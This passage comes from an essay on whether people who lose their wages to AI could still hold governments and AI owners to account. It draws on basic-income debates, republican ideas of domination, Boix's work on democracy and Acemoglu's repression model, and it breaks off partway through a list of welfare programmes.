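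This mechanism differs from the loss of leverage. A strike can work even if the employer despises the strikers, whereas Autor and Thompson are concerned with whether people accept each other's right to a share. Their American evidence comes from a country where most working-age adults have jobs and can look down on those who do not. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, that majority would no longer exist, and much of the stigma might disappear with it. The owners whose taxes paid for the transfers would be the most likely to keep seeing the public as claimants, and they could have a great deal of influence despite being few.

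For this reason, Autor and Thompson would rather give everyone a substantial ownership stake from birth, with voting rights, than pay a basic income, which they point out needs continuous political support. They also doubt that people should rely on the generosity of the rich, and ask readers to imagine a society in which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made all the major decisions about resources.

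### Acting while workers are still needed

If citizens' leverage is going to decline, it makes sense to use it early. In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) recommend strengthening workers' power and steering AI toward systems that help people do their jobs rather than replace them. In a later summary, they say this includes promoting unions and giving workers a say in how employers use technology, especially in white-collar fields. They also want to limit the influence of money on politics, for example through public funding of campaigns. They hope that less inequality and stronger democracy can reinforce each other, just as inequality and weak democracy do.

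The labor policies can work only for a limited time. Korinek and Lockwood cite work in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that steering technology to complement labor stops being effective once labor has lost most of its value. A union can bargain over AI only while its members are costly to replace, as the dockworkers and screenwriters were.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the tokens (small units of text or other data) that AI systems process, similarly argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that had lost its incentive to pass the tax would presumably also have lost its incentive to keep it. Early laws help only if they are hard to undo, for example because they give citizens assets of their own or because a government that repealed them would lose the next election.

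### Leverage that does not come from work

Critics of the argument can point to several kinds of pressure that people without jobs could still apply, including through what they buy. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States, and a boycott would still threaten a company that sells to the public even if its customers lived on a basic income. A chatbot company, for example, might accept outside audits to keep its subscribers. But a boycott mostly moves money from one company to another. If owners paid for the public's income through their taxes, the public's spending would only return the owners' own money to them as a group. Drago and Laine think that companies could eventually trade mainly with each other and with governments, which would leave most of them with no ordinary customers to lose.

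The law also restrains governments, and people can sue whether or not they have a job. A tenant living on a basic income, for example, could sue the housing office over its AI system. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might struggle to use the courts without AI's help. The law probably protects people well against a single office or company, but less well against a government that has decided to ignore it and no longer needs many human officials to do so.

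People without work would still be numerous, and they would have time to protest. They could block roads, occupy buildings and make a city very hard to govern. Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt has led some autocrats to build welfare states, but argue that a ruler who concedes under threat can return to repression later, and that surveillance and drones would weaken the threat. Their argument is plausible for a dictatorship with reliable automated forces, but less so for a democracy whose police are still mostly human and whose leaders would have to explain any casualties to voters.

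Owners are not a single group either. Carvalho notes that other scholars partly attribute past reforms to competition within the elite, with one faction seeking public support against another. An AI company losing to a larger rival might well campaign for tougher inspection of the rival's systems, and landowners and energy companies might want AI companies to pay more tax. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025, Carvalho thought it more likely that AI would become cheap enough for small organizations to run. If that happened, a few companies could not threaten to cut off a whole country's access to it. But rival owners could still agree to keep their own taxes low, and Carvalho thinks elites might stop needing workers even if the AI industry stayed competitive.

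The most serious objection is that elected politicians need votes whether or not they need workers. A mayor who needs 50,000 votes gains as much from the vote of someone on a basic income as from that of a plumber or nurse. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point in response to fears of an AI oligarchy, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct redistribution to those who lose their jobs. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2021) likewise expects that growth and responsive democratic governments may soften AI's effects.

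Voters might also act long before they lost their leverage. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that they would be furious at being shut out of a booming economy and might prevent the boom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A vote to slow automation while people's labor still mattered would be one such interruption.

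The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* replies that people's means of resistance all depend on human labor being scarce, and that a population without scarce labor "has no leverage in any negotiation". That claim is too strong, because an unemployed person's vote counts the same as anyone else's. Drago and Laine themselves list votes among the reasons governments care about people, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

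A weaker and more convincing form of the reply is that votes may work well without economic leverage until a government decides to ignore them. A government that loses an ordinary election leaves office without anyone having to strike or riot. If it refused to leave, people would need some way to force it out, and in the past they have relied on workers striking, taxpayers withholding taxes and soldiers disobeying orders. AI would make refusing less risky for a government, but it would not make every government want to refuse.

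Voters who kept their power could use it to demand an income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this would solve the problem of lost wages but further weaken citizens' leverage over the government. Citizens would depend on the government for their living as it came to rely less on them, which would give it economic leverage over them.

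## The view that a guaranteed income makes citizens more independent

Many republican philosophers share the old fear of dependence but think a payment from the state could end it. They argue that if everyone receives the payment and no official can withhold it, people no longer have to please an employer or a husband to eat. Thomas Paine made an early version of this case in *Agrarian Justice* (1796). He argued that private ownership of land had robbed most people of their natural inheritance, and proposed a tax on landed property to pay ten pounds a year to everyone aged fifty or over. He insisted that this was "a right, and not a charity" (quoted in Domènech and Raventós 2008, *Republicanism and Basic Income*).

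### Being able to leave an employer or a husband

In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, Pettit (2007) argues for a basic income as protection against domination, the power to interfere in someone's choices at will and without serious consequences. A waitress who knows that her manager can cut her shifts and easily replace her will laugh at his jokes and keep quiet about unpaid overtime. If she had a basic income, she could afford to leave. Her manager would know this, so he might treat her well enough to keep her.

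The same reasoning applies within families. O'Shea's *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* describes a wife with no income of her own whose husband decides each month whether to give her housekeeping money or spend it on drink and betting. He dominates her even in the months when he gives her the money. A basic income paid to each person rather than each household would give her money that he does not control.

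Pettit wants people to hold this income as a right that a government cannot easily cancel. In an earlier book he wrote that public support must not have "the aspect of a gift that may be withdrawn", even on the whim of a parliamentary majority. He also wants both rich and poor to receive it, so that people who live on it don't have to identify themselves as a separate class that needs others' goodwill. This removes much of the stigma. Paying everyone also protects the income from political attack, because a government that cut it would be taking money from every voter.

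Frank Lovett supports the same policy on the more general principle that societies should minimize total domination. In *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009), he concludes that a free market combined with an unconditional basic income would do this best. He objects even to a plain means test because officials must use their own judgment in applying it, and the people they judge are too vulnerable for the usual safeguards to work (quoted in Taylor, *Donation without Domination*, 2018). An official might have to decide, for example, whether a claimant's boyfriend stays over often enough to count as part of her household, whereas a basic income requires no such decisions.

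### Independence as a form of property

Some supporters of basic income think Pettit neglects property, which mattered most to earlier republicans. Raventós (2013), in *A republican call for a basic income*, complains that Pettit writes about domination in general and blurs its connection with property. Aristotle, Cicero, Kant and Robespierre disagreed about who should be free, but they all thought a free man needed his own means of living. Oligarchic republicans reserved property and political rights for a few, while democratic republicans wanted to make everyone materially independent.

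Domènech and Raventós trace the democratic tradition to Athens after 461 BC, where, by their account, the poor won land redistribution, an end to debt slavery, and pay for holding public office. Athenian democrats introduced the pay so that poor men could afford to take part in government, which is a counterexample to the belief that public money makes people servile. But those men usually had a farm or a trade to go back to.

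Raventós thinks a basic income could make modern workers independent, as land did for farmers. Strikers could live on it for as long as a dispute lasted, making it an "unconditional and inexhaustible resistance fund". But it would last only if the government kept paying, and a government that sided with the employers might stop. Raventós also warns that freedom cannot survive if property becomes so concentrated that a handful of people can override everyone else.

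In *Republicanism and the political economy of democracy*, Casassas and De Wispelaere (2016) respond to this danger by adding to the basic income a ceiling on economic power and democratic control over economic institutions. The ceiling could limit wealth itself, or it could let fortunes grow but restrict what their owners do with them, as Franklin Roosevelt's antitrust officials did in the 1930s and 1940s. They lean toward limiting wealth, and AI provides an argument for this preference, since a regulator would have trouble restraining a company that the whole population depended on for income.

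They also argue that independence does not rise smoothly with the size of the payment. A small basic income might make people better off without making them any freer, until it is large enough for them to refuse something, such as a degrading job. They say the payment must also be unconditional, because people who escape poverty through conditional relief exchange domination by private individuals for domination by the state. They oppose replacing every other public service with a single cash payment, since people who had to buy health insurance at market prices might gain very little independence from it.

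### Why being able to leave may not be enough

Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, accepts that a right to leave the labor market would protect people's freedom inside it, but doubts that it would protect them elsewhere. If people have so little power that they need a basic income to stand up to employers, they may be open to subordination in other parts of life even with one. For example, a tenant with a basic income can quit a bad job, but if she cannot afford her rent without the city's help, she cannot avoid the AI system that the city housing office uses.

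Leaving a job can also be too great a loss for people who would never fall into poverty. Drugge (2025) points out in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* that people judge a loss against what they have now. They take on rents and other commitments that match their pay, and a sudden drop in income frightens them even if they could survive it. In 2022, a single Dane without children who had earned two-thirds of the average wage received 78% of their former net income in the early months of unemployment, compared with an OECD average of 65%. Drugge thinks no plausible basic income could match the Danish figure, so replacing unemployment insurance with a basic income would leave many workers more afraid of their employers.

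Other workers would gain from the change. Unemployment insurance often excludes people with casual or part-time jobs, and even those who qualify may worry that an official will reject their claim. They would already be receiving a basic income when they lost their jobs, and Drugge argues that this certainty makes it more useful than its size suggests. It would also support people who wanted to leave the labor market for good, which unemployment insurance does not.

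Drugge's point about losses applies to payments as well as wages. Suppose an AI company paid every resident of a town $3,000 a month on top of a guaranteed $1,000 from the state. No one would starve if the company stopped paying, but residents whose housing costs $2,000 a month would be very reluctant to provoke it. A guaranteed minimum therefore only partly protects people from a company that pays them much more.

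Left republicans, who want socialist institutions for republican reasons, share Gourevitch's objection that workers can usually leave one employer only for another. O'Shea quotes a comparison of such a worker to "a prisoner whose jailer tosses him a bunch of keys to identical cells". He supports a basic income alongside free public services, public ownership of productive property and workers' control within firms. He doubts spreading share ownership would be enough, because small shareholders receive dividends but have little say over how a company is run, and lose money if it fails. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even when a basic income lets those workers leave employment altogether.

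Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, replies that people are dominated in the republican sense only if they are subject to some agent's will. Workers who must find an employer, though not any particular one, are unfree, but Kandiyali thinks the ordinary idea of freedom as the absence of obstacles describes their situation better. The republican idea fits the power of a particular boss over his staff. It would also fit a population whose only income was a guaranteed payment, because everyone would know who could stop it.

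The loss of paid work would make some of the left republican remedies less useful. Workplace votes would not help people without jobs, and O'Shea assumed that wage labor would last for decades even if the most extreme predictions about automation came true. Public ownership would still be possible. If the state owned the AI systems that produced most goods, citizens could in principle use elections both to direct the AI and to share the income. But one government would then run the AI, own most of the economy and pay the public, so citizens who lost control of the government would also lose control of the AI, the economy and their own income. O'Shea wants to avoid this concentration through many self-managing workplaces, which are difficult to arrange when few people work.

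A guaranteed income also doesn't settle who decides what AI is for. *The future of work* (2021) argues that societies should do more than pay a basic income to people who lose out because of AI, and should hold an inclusive public deliberation about how developers build it. Someone with a comfortable income but no part in those decisions would not be overseeing AI.

### When the payment is the only income

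Pettit's basic income is something workers can fall back on if they leave or lose their jobs. A waitress who earns $2,000 a month and receives $1,000 from the state can defy her manager because she would still have the state payment, and she can defy the government because she would still have her wages.

If AI takes over a worker's job and the government raises her guaranteed income to $3,000 to replace her lost wages, her total income stays the same. But one government decision could now take away all of it, and she would have no wages to fall back on. Trials of basic income can't show how people would behave in this position, since the participants could still look for jobs.

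Pettit answers the worry about the state by arguing that interference is domination only if it is arbitrary, meaning that whoever interferes does not have to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A state can tax people without each person's permission, but it does not dominate them if they can challenge the tax in public debate, in court and at elections, and sometimes win. By the same reasoning, a state that its citizens control does not dominate them by paying them an income.

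This is a good answer for a country where nobody doubts that citizens control the state. If the question is whether they could keep control after losing their wages, the answer becomes circular:

1. People who live on the payment are independent if the government cannot stop it at will.
2. The government cannot stop it at will if citizens control the government.
3. Citizens control the government only if they can criticize it and organize against it without fearing for their living.
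4. They can do so without fear only if they are independent.

The arrangement described in a circular argument might still work, although the argument cannot prove that people would be safe. Casassas and De Wispelaere call their version a "virtuous circle", in which economic security helps citizens hold power to account, and doing so protects their economic security. A country that entered the age of AI with honest elections and outspoken citizens might keep both for generations. The process could also run in reverse. If a government stopped the payments of a few hundred critics and got away with it, others would become more cautious, and the next cut would be easier. This is less likely today because many critics live on wages that the government does not pay.

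Citizens control the government by majority, and a majority may be happy to see the government cut off payments to an unpopular minority. A universal income helps protect that minority because a government that wanted to stop paying one group would have to change a rule that covers everyone, or break it openly. Under a conditional benefit, it could tell officials to check that group's claims more strictly.

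### What could break the circle

The payment would need protection that does not depend on frightened people being brave. Pettit and Lovett would put it in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not abolish it. Taylor notes that this would also make a basic income harder to introduce, and that the cost is already a serious obstacle. If the United States had converted all its public social spending except health care into a basic income in 2013, each person would have received about $5,600, less than half the poverty line for a single adult. Swiss voters rejected a generous scheme by 77% to 23% in 2016. A highly automated economy could presumably afford much more, but a supermajority would still have to approve it, ideally before most people had lost their jobs.

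The wording of the guarantee would also matter. Brazil passed a law in 2004 that gave every citizen a right to a basic income but made it subject to the budget, and successive governments did not fund it. A fixed sum would lose value without anyone voting to cut it. At 3% annual inflation, $1,000 a month would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years. A constitution could tie the payment to prices or to national income, though someone would still have to calculate the index honestly.

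Courts could enforce such a rule, and recipients would not need a majority to bring a case. Judges would probably be more useful to a single critic whose payment has stopped than to a population whose payment is too small. To restore one person's payment, they only have to order officials to follow the law, but to raise everyone's, they have to tell a legislature how to spend a large part of the national income, which many judges are reluctant to do.

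Taylor proposes that several private charities support the poor, instead of a single payer. The state would subsidize the charities, inform people about the alternatives and prevent the charities from colluding. A recipient whom one charity mistreated could go to another, much as a cook can change restaurants. Pettit concedes that needy people depend on no one in particular if enough benefactors are ready to help. Taylor contrasts this with Pullman, Illinois, a company town that the industrialist George Pullman built in the early 1880s. Pullman kept competing charities out of the town. His workers had good housing, free schools and a park with a lake, and in return they accepted home inspections, a ban on alcohol and limits on speech and the press.

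This competition is harder to imagine in an economy run by AI. Restaurants compete for cooks because they profit from the cooking, but people whose labor nobody needs have little to offer a payer. Taylor suggests that donors receive gratitude, status and the satisfaction of doing good. He accepts that these motives would produce too little giving without state subsidies, so the scheme needs a government willing to fund and police it. State spending also tends to displace private giving, by between 50 and 73 cents for each dollar in studies that Taylor cites, so a large public payment could leave people with few other payers. The payers would also have to be independent of one another, because four funds that all drew their money from the same AI company would give people no more protection than one.

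Governments could also hand over assets in advance. Casassas and De Wispelaere mention Thomas Skidmore, a nineteenth-century American who wanted to give every young adult a single capital grant, paid for by a tax on wealth. A government can end a monthly payment by not sending the next one, but to recover a grant it has to take something from people, which requires more work, attracts more attention and worries other property owners. But the grant protects people only while they have it, and some would spend it or invest it badly.

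### A test for any payer

Whoever pays, and whatever they call the payment, four questions show how much power they have over the recipient:

- Can the payer stop or shrink the payment at will?
- What would it cost the payer to do so, in money, votes, lawsuits or unrest?
- What conditions does the recipient have to meet, and who decides whether they have met them?
- What else could the recipient live on?

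The answers affect how much a person risks by speaking out. Let *p* be the chance that criticism costs her the payment, *B* the monthly payment, and *F* the monthly income she could fall back on. Her expected loss is then

*p* × (*B* − *F*)

The first three questions mostly concern *p*, and the last concerns *F*. Suppose a woman receives $3,000 a month and thinks there is a 2% chance of losing it if she testifies against the housing office. Her expected loss is $60 a month if she has no other possible income, and $20 if she could earn $2,000 elsewhere. Without that alternative, the law would have to reduce the chance of losing the payment to about 0.7% to bring her expected loss down to $20. Legal protection therefore has to improve as other sources of income disappear, just to leave people as free to speak as they were before.

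The formula probably understates the difference, because a small chance of having nothing to live on frightens people more than its average cost suggests. The formula also shows why a payer doesn't have to punish many people. If a government stopped one well-known critic's payment, everyone else might raise their own estimate of *p*.

### When the payer is kind

The owners of AI might pay people generously and never threaten anyone. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that kindness would not make such power acceptable. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if computers gained control, they might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Many researchers have since looked for ways to make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, care about people's welfare. Sparrow replies that even a kind owner's pet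 can run around the house only for as long as the owner allows.

Sparrow takes from Pettit the idea that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers have to listen to the people they rule and justify their decisions to them, and people who are not convinced have to be able to stop the rulers, as a last resort by overthrowing them. A friendly superintelligence might listen carefully, but people could not stop it. Sparrow thinks it would have to be incapable of acting against people. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone would be insufficient, because people's safety would still depend on what it happened to want.

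Sparrow is writing about the power of superintelligent AI in general, but his reasoning also applies to an AI company that supports a population with regular payments. The company's board might consult residents, publish its reasons and raise the payment every year, but residents who could not stop it from ending the payment would still have good reason not to annoy it. An AI system that only sent out money under a law that citizens could change would be no more of a master than a bank's computer is now, and Sparrow accepts that people can use AI as a tool in this way. If the system itself decided whom to pay and no human could overrule it, recipients would not even have a board to sue or persuade.

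People who define freedom as the absence of interference will disagree with Sparrow, because in their view a population with plenty of money and no interference has lost nothing. Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes be right to accept life as an AI's pets, provided they recognize what they are giving up. Whichever view of freedom is right, democratic oversight of AI requires people to investigate and criticize whoever controls the AI, and people who live on the goodwill of that company or system are badly placed to do either. A law forbidding the company to stop paying them would make them safer, as long as they could still make the government enforce it.

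## The view that votes and institutions matter more than the source of income

Elected governments have forced powerful companies to obey unwelcome laws for more than a century, and politicians need votes whether or not they need workers. On this view, people in an established democracy could lose their wages and still control the government and, through it, AI. Boix makes this case most fully in his 2021 chapter, though he attaches several conditions.

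### When losers accept an election

A democracy lasts only while the losers of an election would rather accept the result than overturn it. Boix therefore asks when the rich, who are always a minority, would accept losing.

Wealthy people have less to fear from majority rule when people's interests do not diverge too far, since a wide income gap gives the majority more reason to raise taxes. They also have less to fear in a rich society, where they can tolerate higher taxes because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. They are also safer if they can move their assets abroad. A hostile government could ruin a landowner because he cannot move his fields, whereas a software company can leave.

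The rich also have to consider how hard it would be to exclude other people from voting, whether by fraud, law or force. That depends partly on weapons and partly on information. Dictators rarely know whose support is sincere, and arresting people indiscriminately tends to provoke a backlash. Automated surveillance and policing could make exclusion easier. Boix expects countries with strong courts and an active civil society to restrain the use of these tools by law, but expects AI to strengthen rulers who are already authoritarian.

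None of these conditions involves wages. Like Bell and Korinek, Boix sees the danger mainly in inequality, so a country that taxed its AI owners and gave everyone a good income might satisfy every condition even if no one had a job.

### Partial and full automation

Boix thought the most likely scenario was what he calls quasi-automation, in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. Conflict then stays mild if schools can prepare enough people for skilled jobs and enough of those jobs exist. Under full automation, nobody works, and the only economic division is between people who own capital and people who do not. In both scenarios, average income in rich countries rises, and so does inequality. Under full automation, inequality becomes extreme unless machines are cheap enough for many people to own.

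Poorer countries face worse prospects. A clothing company that sews shirts in Bangladesh because wages are low has little reason to stay once robots do the sewing, and may move production closer to its customers. Middle-income countries could lose their export industries, and the poorest might never build any. Boix expects democracy to become more fragile there, because governments would have less money to ease the conflict.

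Boix's optimism about rich countries rests largely on their record. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half occurred in countries with incomes below $2,500 a person and another third in countries with incomes between $2,500 and $5,000. None occurred above $10,000, or roughly $20,000 in today's money. He also cites research on every sovereign state since 1900 which found that a high level of development cancels the harm that inequality does to democracy. This finding counts against the explanation that rich countries were stable in the twentieth century because they were also fairly equal.

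The record stops before the 2010s, when Hungary's elected government changed the courts, the media and the election rules in its own favor, even though the country was probably above Boix's income line. More importantly, most households in nearly all of these rich democracies lived on wages or on pensions that workers paid for, so the figures can't be used to tell whether wealth protected democracy by itself or only in countries that also needed their workers.

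### How elections could correct the damage

If AI put a third of a country's office workers out of a job, an opposition party would promise to tax AI companies and support the unemployed, and the governing party would have to match the offer or risk losing. Whoever won would have a reason to deliver, and as hardship eased, fewer people would want to abandon democracy. Boix calls this process "re-equilibration". His list of possible responses includes laws that block a technology, so voters could use the same process to restrict AI as well as share its profits. A dictator whose own circle is doing well has no comparable reason to respond.

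Boix adds that the shock must not be too sudden or too large. Dorrell notes that Germany's unemployment rate was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the early 2010s, but all three remained democracies.

This view also depends on politicians answering to voters rather than donors. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s. In 2012 they gave 40%, four times as much as organized labor. The economist Paul Krugman thinks the progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy of the postwar decades would very likely have contained AI's harms, but that AI is arriving when American wealth is more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age. This is a serious objection to relying on elections in the United States, but a weaker one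 in countries that limit campaign spending.

The evidence that politicians are responding is only modest so far. Chueri and Törnberg found that speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1% of parliamentary debate in 2026, although their share of all speeches about AI had risen from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8%. Parties offer voters a choice on the issue. Of the radical-left speeches that took a clear view of what AI means for work, about nine in ten described a threat, compared with about a third on the right.

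But the voters most at risk may not choose the parties that want to restrain AI. Standard theories predict that displaced workers will demand more public spending and support left-wing parties, according to *What is Work For?* (2026). Chueri and Törnberg cite several studies in which workers exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, whose speakers mostly favor adopting AI. Most workers have not lost their jobs yet, so it is too early to say that the electoral mechanism has failed.

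The source of people's income could also change what they vote for. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli model households whose preference for automation depends on how much of their income comes from capital rather than labor. In their model, when wealth is concentrated, a system of one person, one vote produces less automation than the market would, while one dollar, one vote may produce too much. By the same logic, voters who had already lost their wages and received a share of AI profits would have reason to want more automation. They might keep their full voting power and use it to oppose inspections that reduced their payments.

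### What has changed since 2021

Boix relied on forecasts that routine, low-skill jobs were the most exposed to automation, and creative, highly skilled jobs the least. *What is Work For?* cites early evidence that AI affects both routine and non-routine mental work. Education, the first remedy on Boix's list, therefore looks less reliable, since a clerk who retrains as an analyst may find AI doing that job too. But lawyers and programmers who lose their jobs may get politicians' attention more easily than factory workers did.

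Boix also thought that AI might help democracy because digital know-how can cross borders. But *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets. This has given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the industry. A government can tax and inspect a data center more easily than software because the building cannot be moved. But by Boix's own reasoning, this also gives the owners more to lose from an election and more reason to influence the result.

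Boix adds in a footnote that if AI could plan a whole economy better than markets do, the state might take over most ownership. Control of the state would then be worth far more than it is now, so people would have much more to lose in an election and would be less willing to accept defeat.

### People who already vote without wages

Millions of retired people, students and unpaid carers already vote without earning wages, and governments adopt policies they want. Since 2011 British governments have, in most years, raised the state pension by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. In 2012 students in Quebec boycotted classes for months over a planned rise in tuition fees. The government lost an election that September, and its successor cancelled the increase. Germany raised the pensions of parents, mostly mothers, who had brought up children born before 1992.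 These groups could not hurt an employer by striking, though older people vote in large numbers.

Pensioners, students and unpaid carers do, however, live among workers. A nurse who votes to protect pensions is protecting her parents now and herself later, and most pensioners believe they earned their pensions through decades of contributions. Students expect to work, and many carers live on a partner's wages. Boix himself writes that successful welfare states rely on sharing risks rather than simply redistributing money, and warns that a basic income could provoke a backlash from people with permanent jobs.

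That backlash, like the stigma against claimants, might fade if nearly everyone lived on transfers. But recipients would still need money from owners who never expected to need the payment themselves. Pensioners today face that problem on a much smaller scale, so their success is weak evidence about a society without wages. If voters adopted a basic income before anyone could tell who would lose their job, it would insure everyone, and people who had paid into it might later regard it as earned.

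Winning a pension is also easier than overseeing AI. A government could raise payments every year while keeping its use of AI secret, and many recipients might be content with that.

### Why wages and institutions might last longer

Wages may not disappear. Manufacturing fell from over a fifth of European jobs in 1970 to less than a tenth by the mid-2010s, and most people found other work. If AI made goods and paperwork very cheap, families could spend the savings on work they still wanted people to do, such as teaching, which Susskind mentions, or caring for a grandparent. Millions of carers and teachers would have more leverage than a population with no jobs, since a strike by carers causes disruption within hours. But if their customers lived on government transfers, these workers' wages would depend indirectly on those payments.

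In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly and so set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If they are right, labor income might decline over decades, which would give voters many elections in which to respond. A decline that gradual would also meet Boix's condition that the shock not be too sudden.

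Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform to keep working. Slowness can also hurt oversight, because a legislature that takes ten years to pass an inspection law may be regulating systems that companies no longer use. A gradual decline could also happen without a crisis that prompts voters to act, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control.

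People have been too pessimistic about democracy under capitalism before. Boix (2023) writes in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that at the height of the first industrial revolution, both the right and the left believed the two were fundamentally at odds. Yet by the middle of the twentieth century, every advanced economy combined them.

Boix's explanation for that success partly supports the opposing view. In his 2021 chapter, he argues that mass production needed semi-skilled workers, whose rising wages reduced inequality and social conflict. Businesses accepted public spending on health and education because it gave them a capable workforce, and he concedes that AI companies with few employees may resist such spending. Democratic institutions may therefore have depended on the same balance of power that people now expect them to preserve. But being needed by employers was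 not enough by itself to give workers political power, since the early factory owners of Manchester also needed their workers, who could not vote.

### Whether owners would turn against democracy

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model this objection mathematically in *Automation and Repression*. In their main model, workers are more likely to revolt as owners' share of income grows relative to theirs. A state that represents the owners can limit automation, share income with workers through taxes, or repress them. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation spreads, because it takes more income to keep workers from revolting, while repression costs a fixed share of output. The state eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. The result holds when companies can also create new kinds of work for people.

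An extension of the model begins with a democracy in which workers are the majority and tax owners as heavily as they can. Owners can accept the tax or back a coup. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how their choice could change. It assumes an output of 100, the same level of automation under both systems, and a 10% chance that a revolt takes everything from the owners if they rule by repression.

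| Owners' share of output before tax | Highest tax voters can impose | Cost of repression | Owners' income under democracy | Owners' expected income under repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 95 | 40% | 20 | 57 | 67.5 |
| 95 | 20% | 20 | 76 | 67.5 |
| 95 | 20% | 5 | 76 | 81 |

With a 40% tax, owners prefer democracy when they receive 40 of the 100 and prefer a coup when they receive 95. Limiting taxes to 20% would make them prefer democracy again, but only while repression stayed expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. Von Knebel (2026) likewise concludes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that automated armies and cheaper repression would favor autocrats, but considers the automation of labor and rising inequality the greater threats to democracy. Voters who had to keep taxes low to prevent a coup would already have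 given up some control, even if every election was fair.

The model assumes that owners can act together and care only about income. Real owners compete, many would refuse to join a coup, and those who tried would need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that Mexico's government repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities responded to similar protests, including the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, by compensating the workers. Stronger democratic institutions may explain the difference. But Americans needed coal for the winter in 1902 and for the war in 1943, so the miners also had a great deal of leverage.

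### What would change each side's mind

People who trust elections should become less confident if, in a rich, long-established democracy with fair elections, large majorities kept voting to tax or inspect AI companies and governments kept failing to do so. They should be more worried still if, after most people in such a country had lost their wages, a government lost an election, refused to leave office, and survived the protests.

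People who think economic leverage is essential should change their minds if labor's share of income fell to perhaps a quarter in several democracies and voters still got the policies they wanted over the next three or four elections. Those policies would have to include raising taxes on owners, maintaining payments to the public and opening AI systems to inspection against the companies' wishes. Similar victories today are weaker evidence because workers can still strike.

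Both tests would come late, after workers had lost much of their power to respond to a bad result. Tax policy could provide an earlier sign. If elected governments shift taxes from workers to AI owners as the labor share falls, elections are having some of the effect that Boix expects. If governments cut owners' taxes while most voters want them raised, the owners are probably gaining influence faster than elections can correct it.

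## Does living on public payments make people less politically active?

Elections can restrain the owners of AI only if people who have lost their wages still vote. Political activity varies widely among people who live on public payments today. American pensioners went from being the least politically active age group to the most active as the public pension system grew, according to *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012). Unemployed people tend to vote much less than others. In the parts of Finland covered by *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen), 36% of unemployed people voted in the 2017 municipal elections, compared with 63% of people with jobs. Pensioners and unemployed people both rely on the state for their income, so dependence alone cannot explain why some recipients vote and others don't.

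Campbell describes two ways a benefit can change people's political behavior. It can give them money and free time, which make it easier to follow politics and vote. Political scientists call this a resource effect. People can also learn about government from how officials treat them when they claim, which is called an interpretive effect. The two effects can work against each other, for example when a generous payment comes with humiliating conditions.

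### What people learn at the benefits office

For *Lessons of welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed Americans who received disability insurance or Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. He concluded that clients treat the benefits office as evidence of how government works in general. A mother whose caseworker ignores her complaints, for example, may expect Congress to ignore her too. Campbell explains that caseworkers' control over welfare payments could seem arbitrary to recipients, who came to distrust government as a whole. They took part in politics even less than their low incomes would predict. Disability insurance followed more formal rules and had milder political effects.

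According to Hirvonen and colleagues, Soss found that welfare recipients rated their own political abilities more highly than other citizens rated theirs, because they were proud of having learned to deal with a difficult system. They stayed out of politics because they thought nobody in government would listen. That belief is different from the servility that Jefferson expected dependence to produce, and it is probably easier to fix, since a government can change how its offices treat people.

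Interviews with a small number of clients cannot show how common these attitudes are. Comparing many recipients with other citizens introduces selection bias, because people on benefits differ from other people before they claim, often in ways that ordinary election surveys do not record. Suppose a man becomes depressed after a divorce, loses his job, claims welfare and stops voting. If researchers compare him with a neighbor who still has a job, they may blame the benefit for a change that the depression caused.

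Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, tried to reduce this problem with a survey of 7,529 parents of young children in large American cities. The survey asked about matters such as drug and alcohol abuse, criminal convictions, unpaid bills and whether parents lived with their child. Bruch and colleagues could therefore compare parents whose lives were similar in these respects. They looked at three programs, all of which serve people with low incomes but treat them differently:

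- Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which replaced the older cash welfare program in 1996, imposes work requirements and time limits. Caseworkers have wide discretion to punish people who break the rules.
- Public housing follows more distant and impersonal rules, with little contact between officials and tenants.
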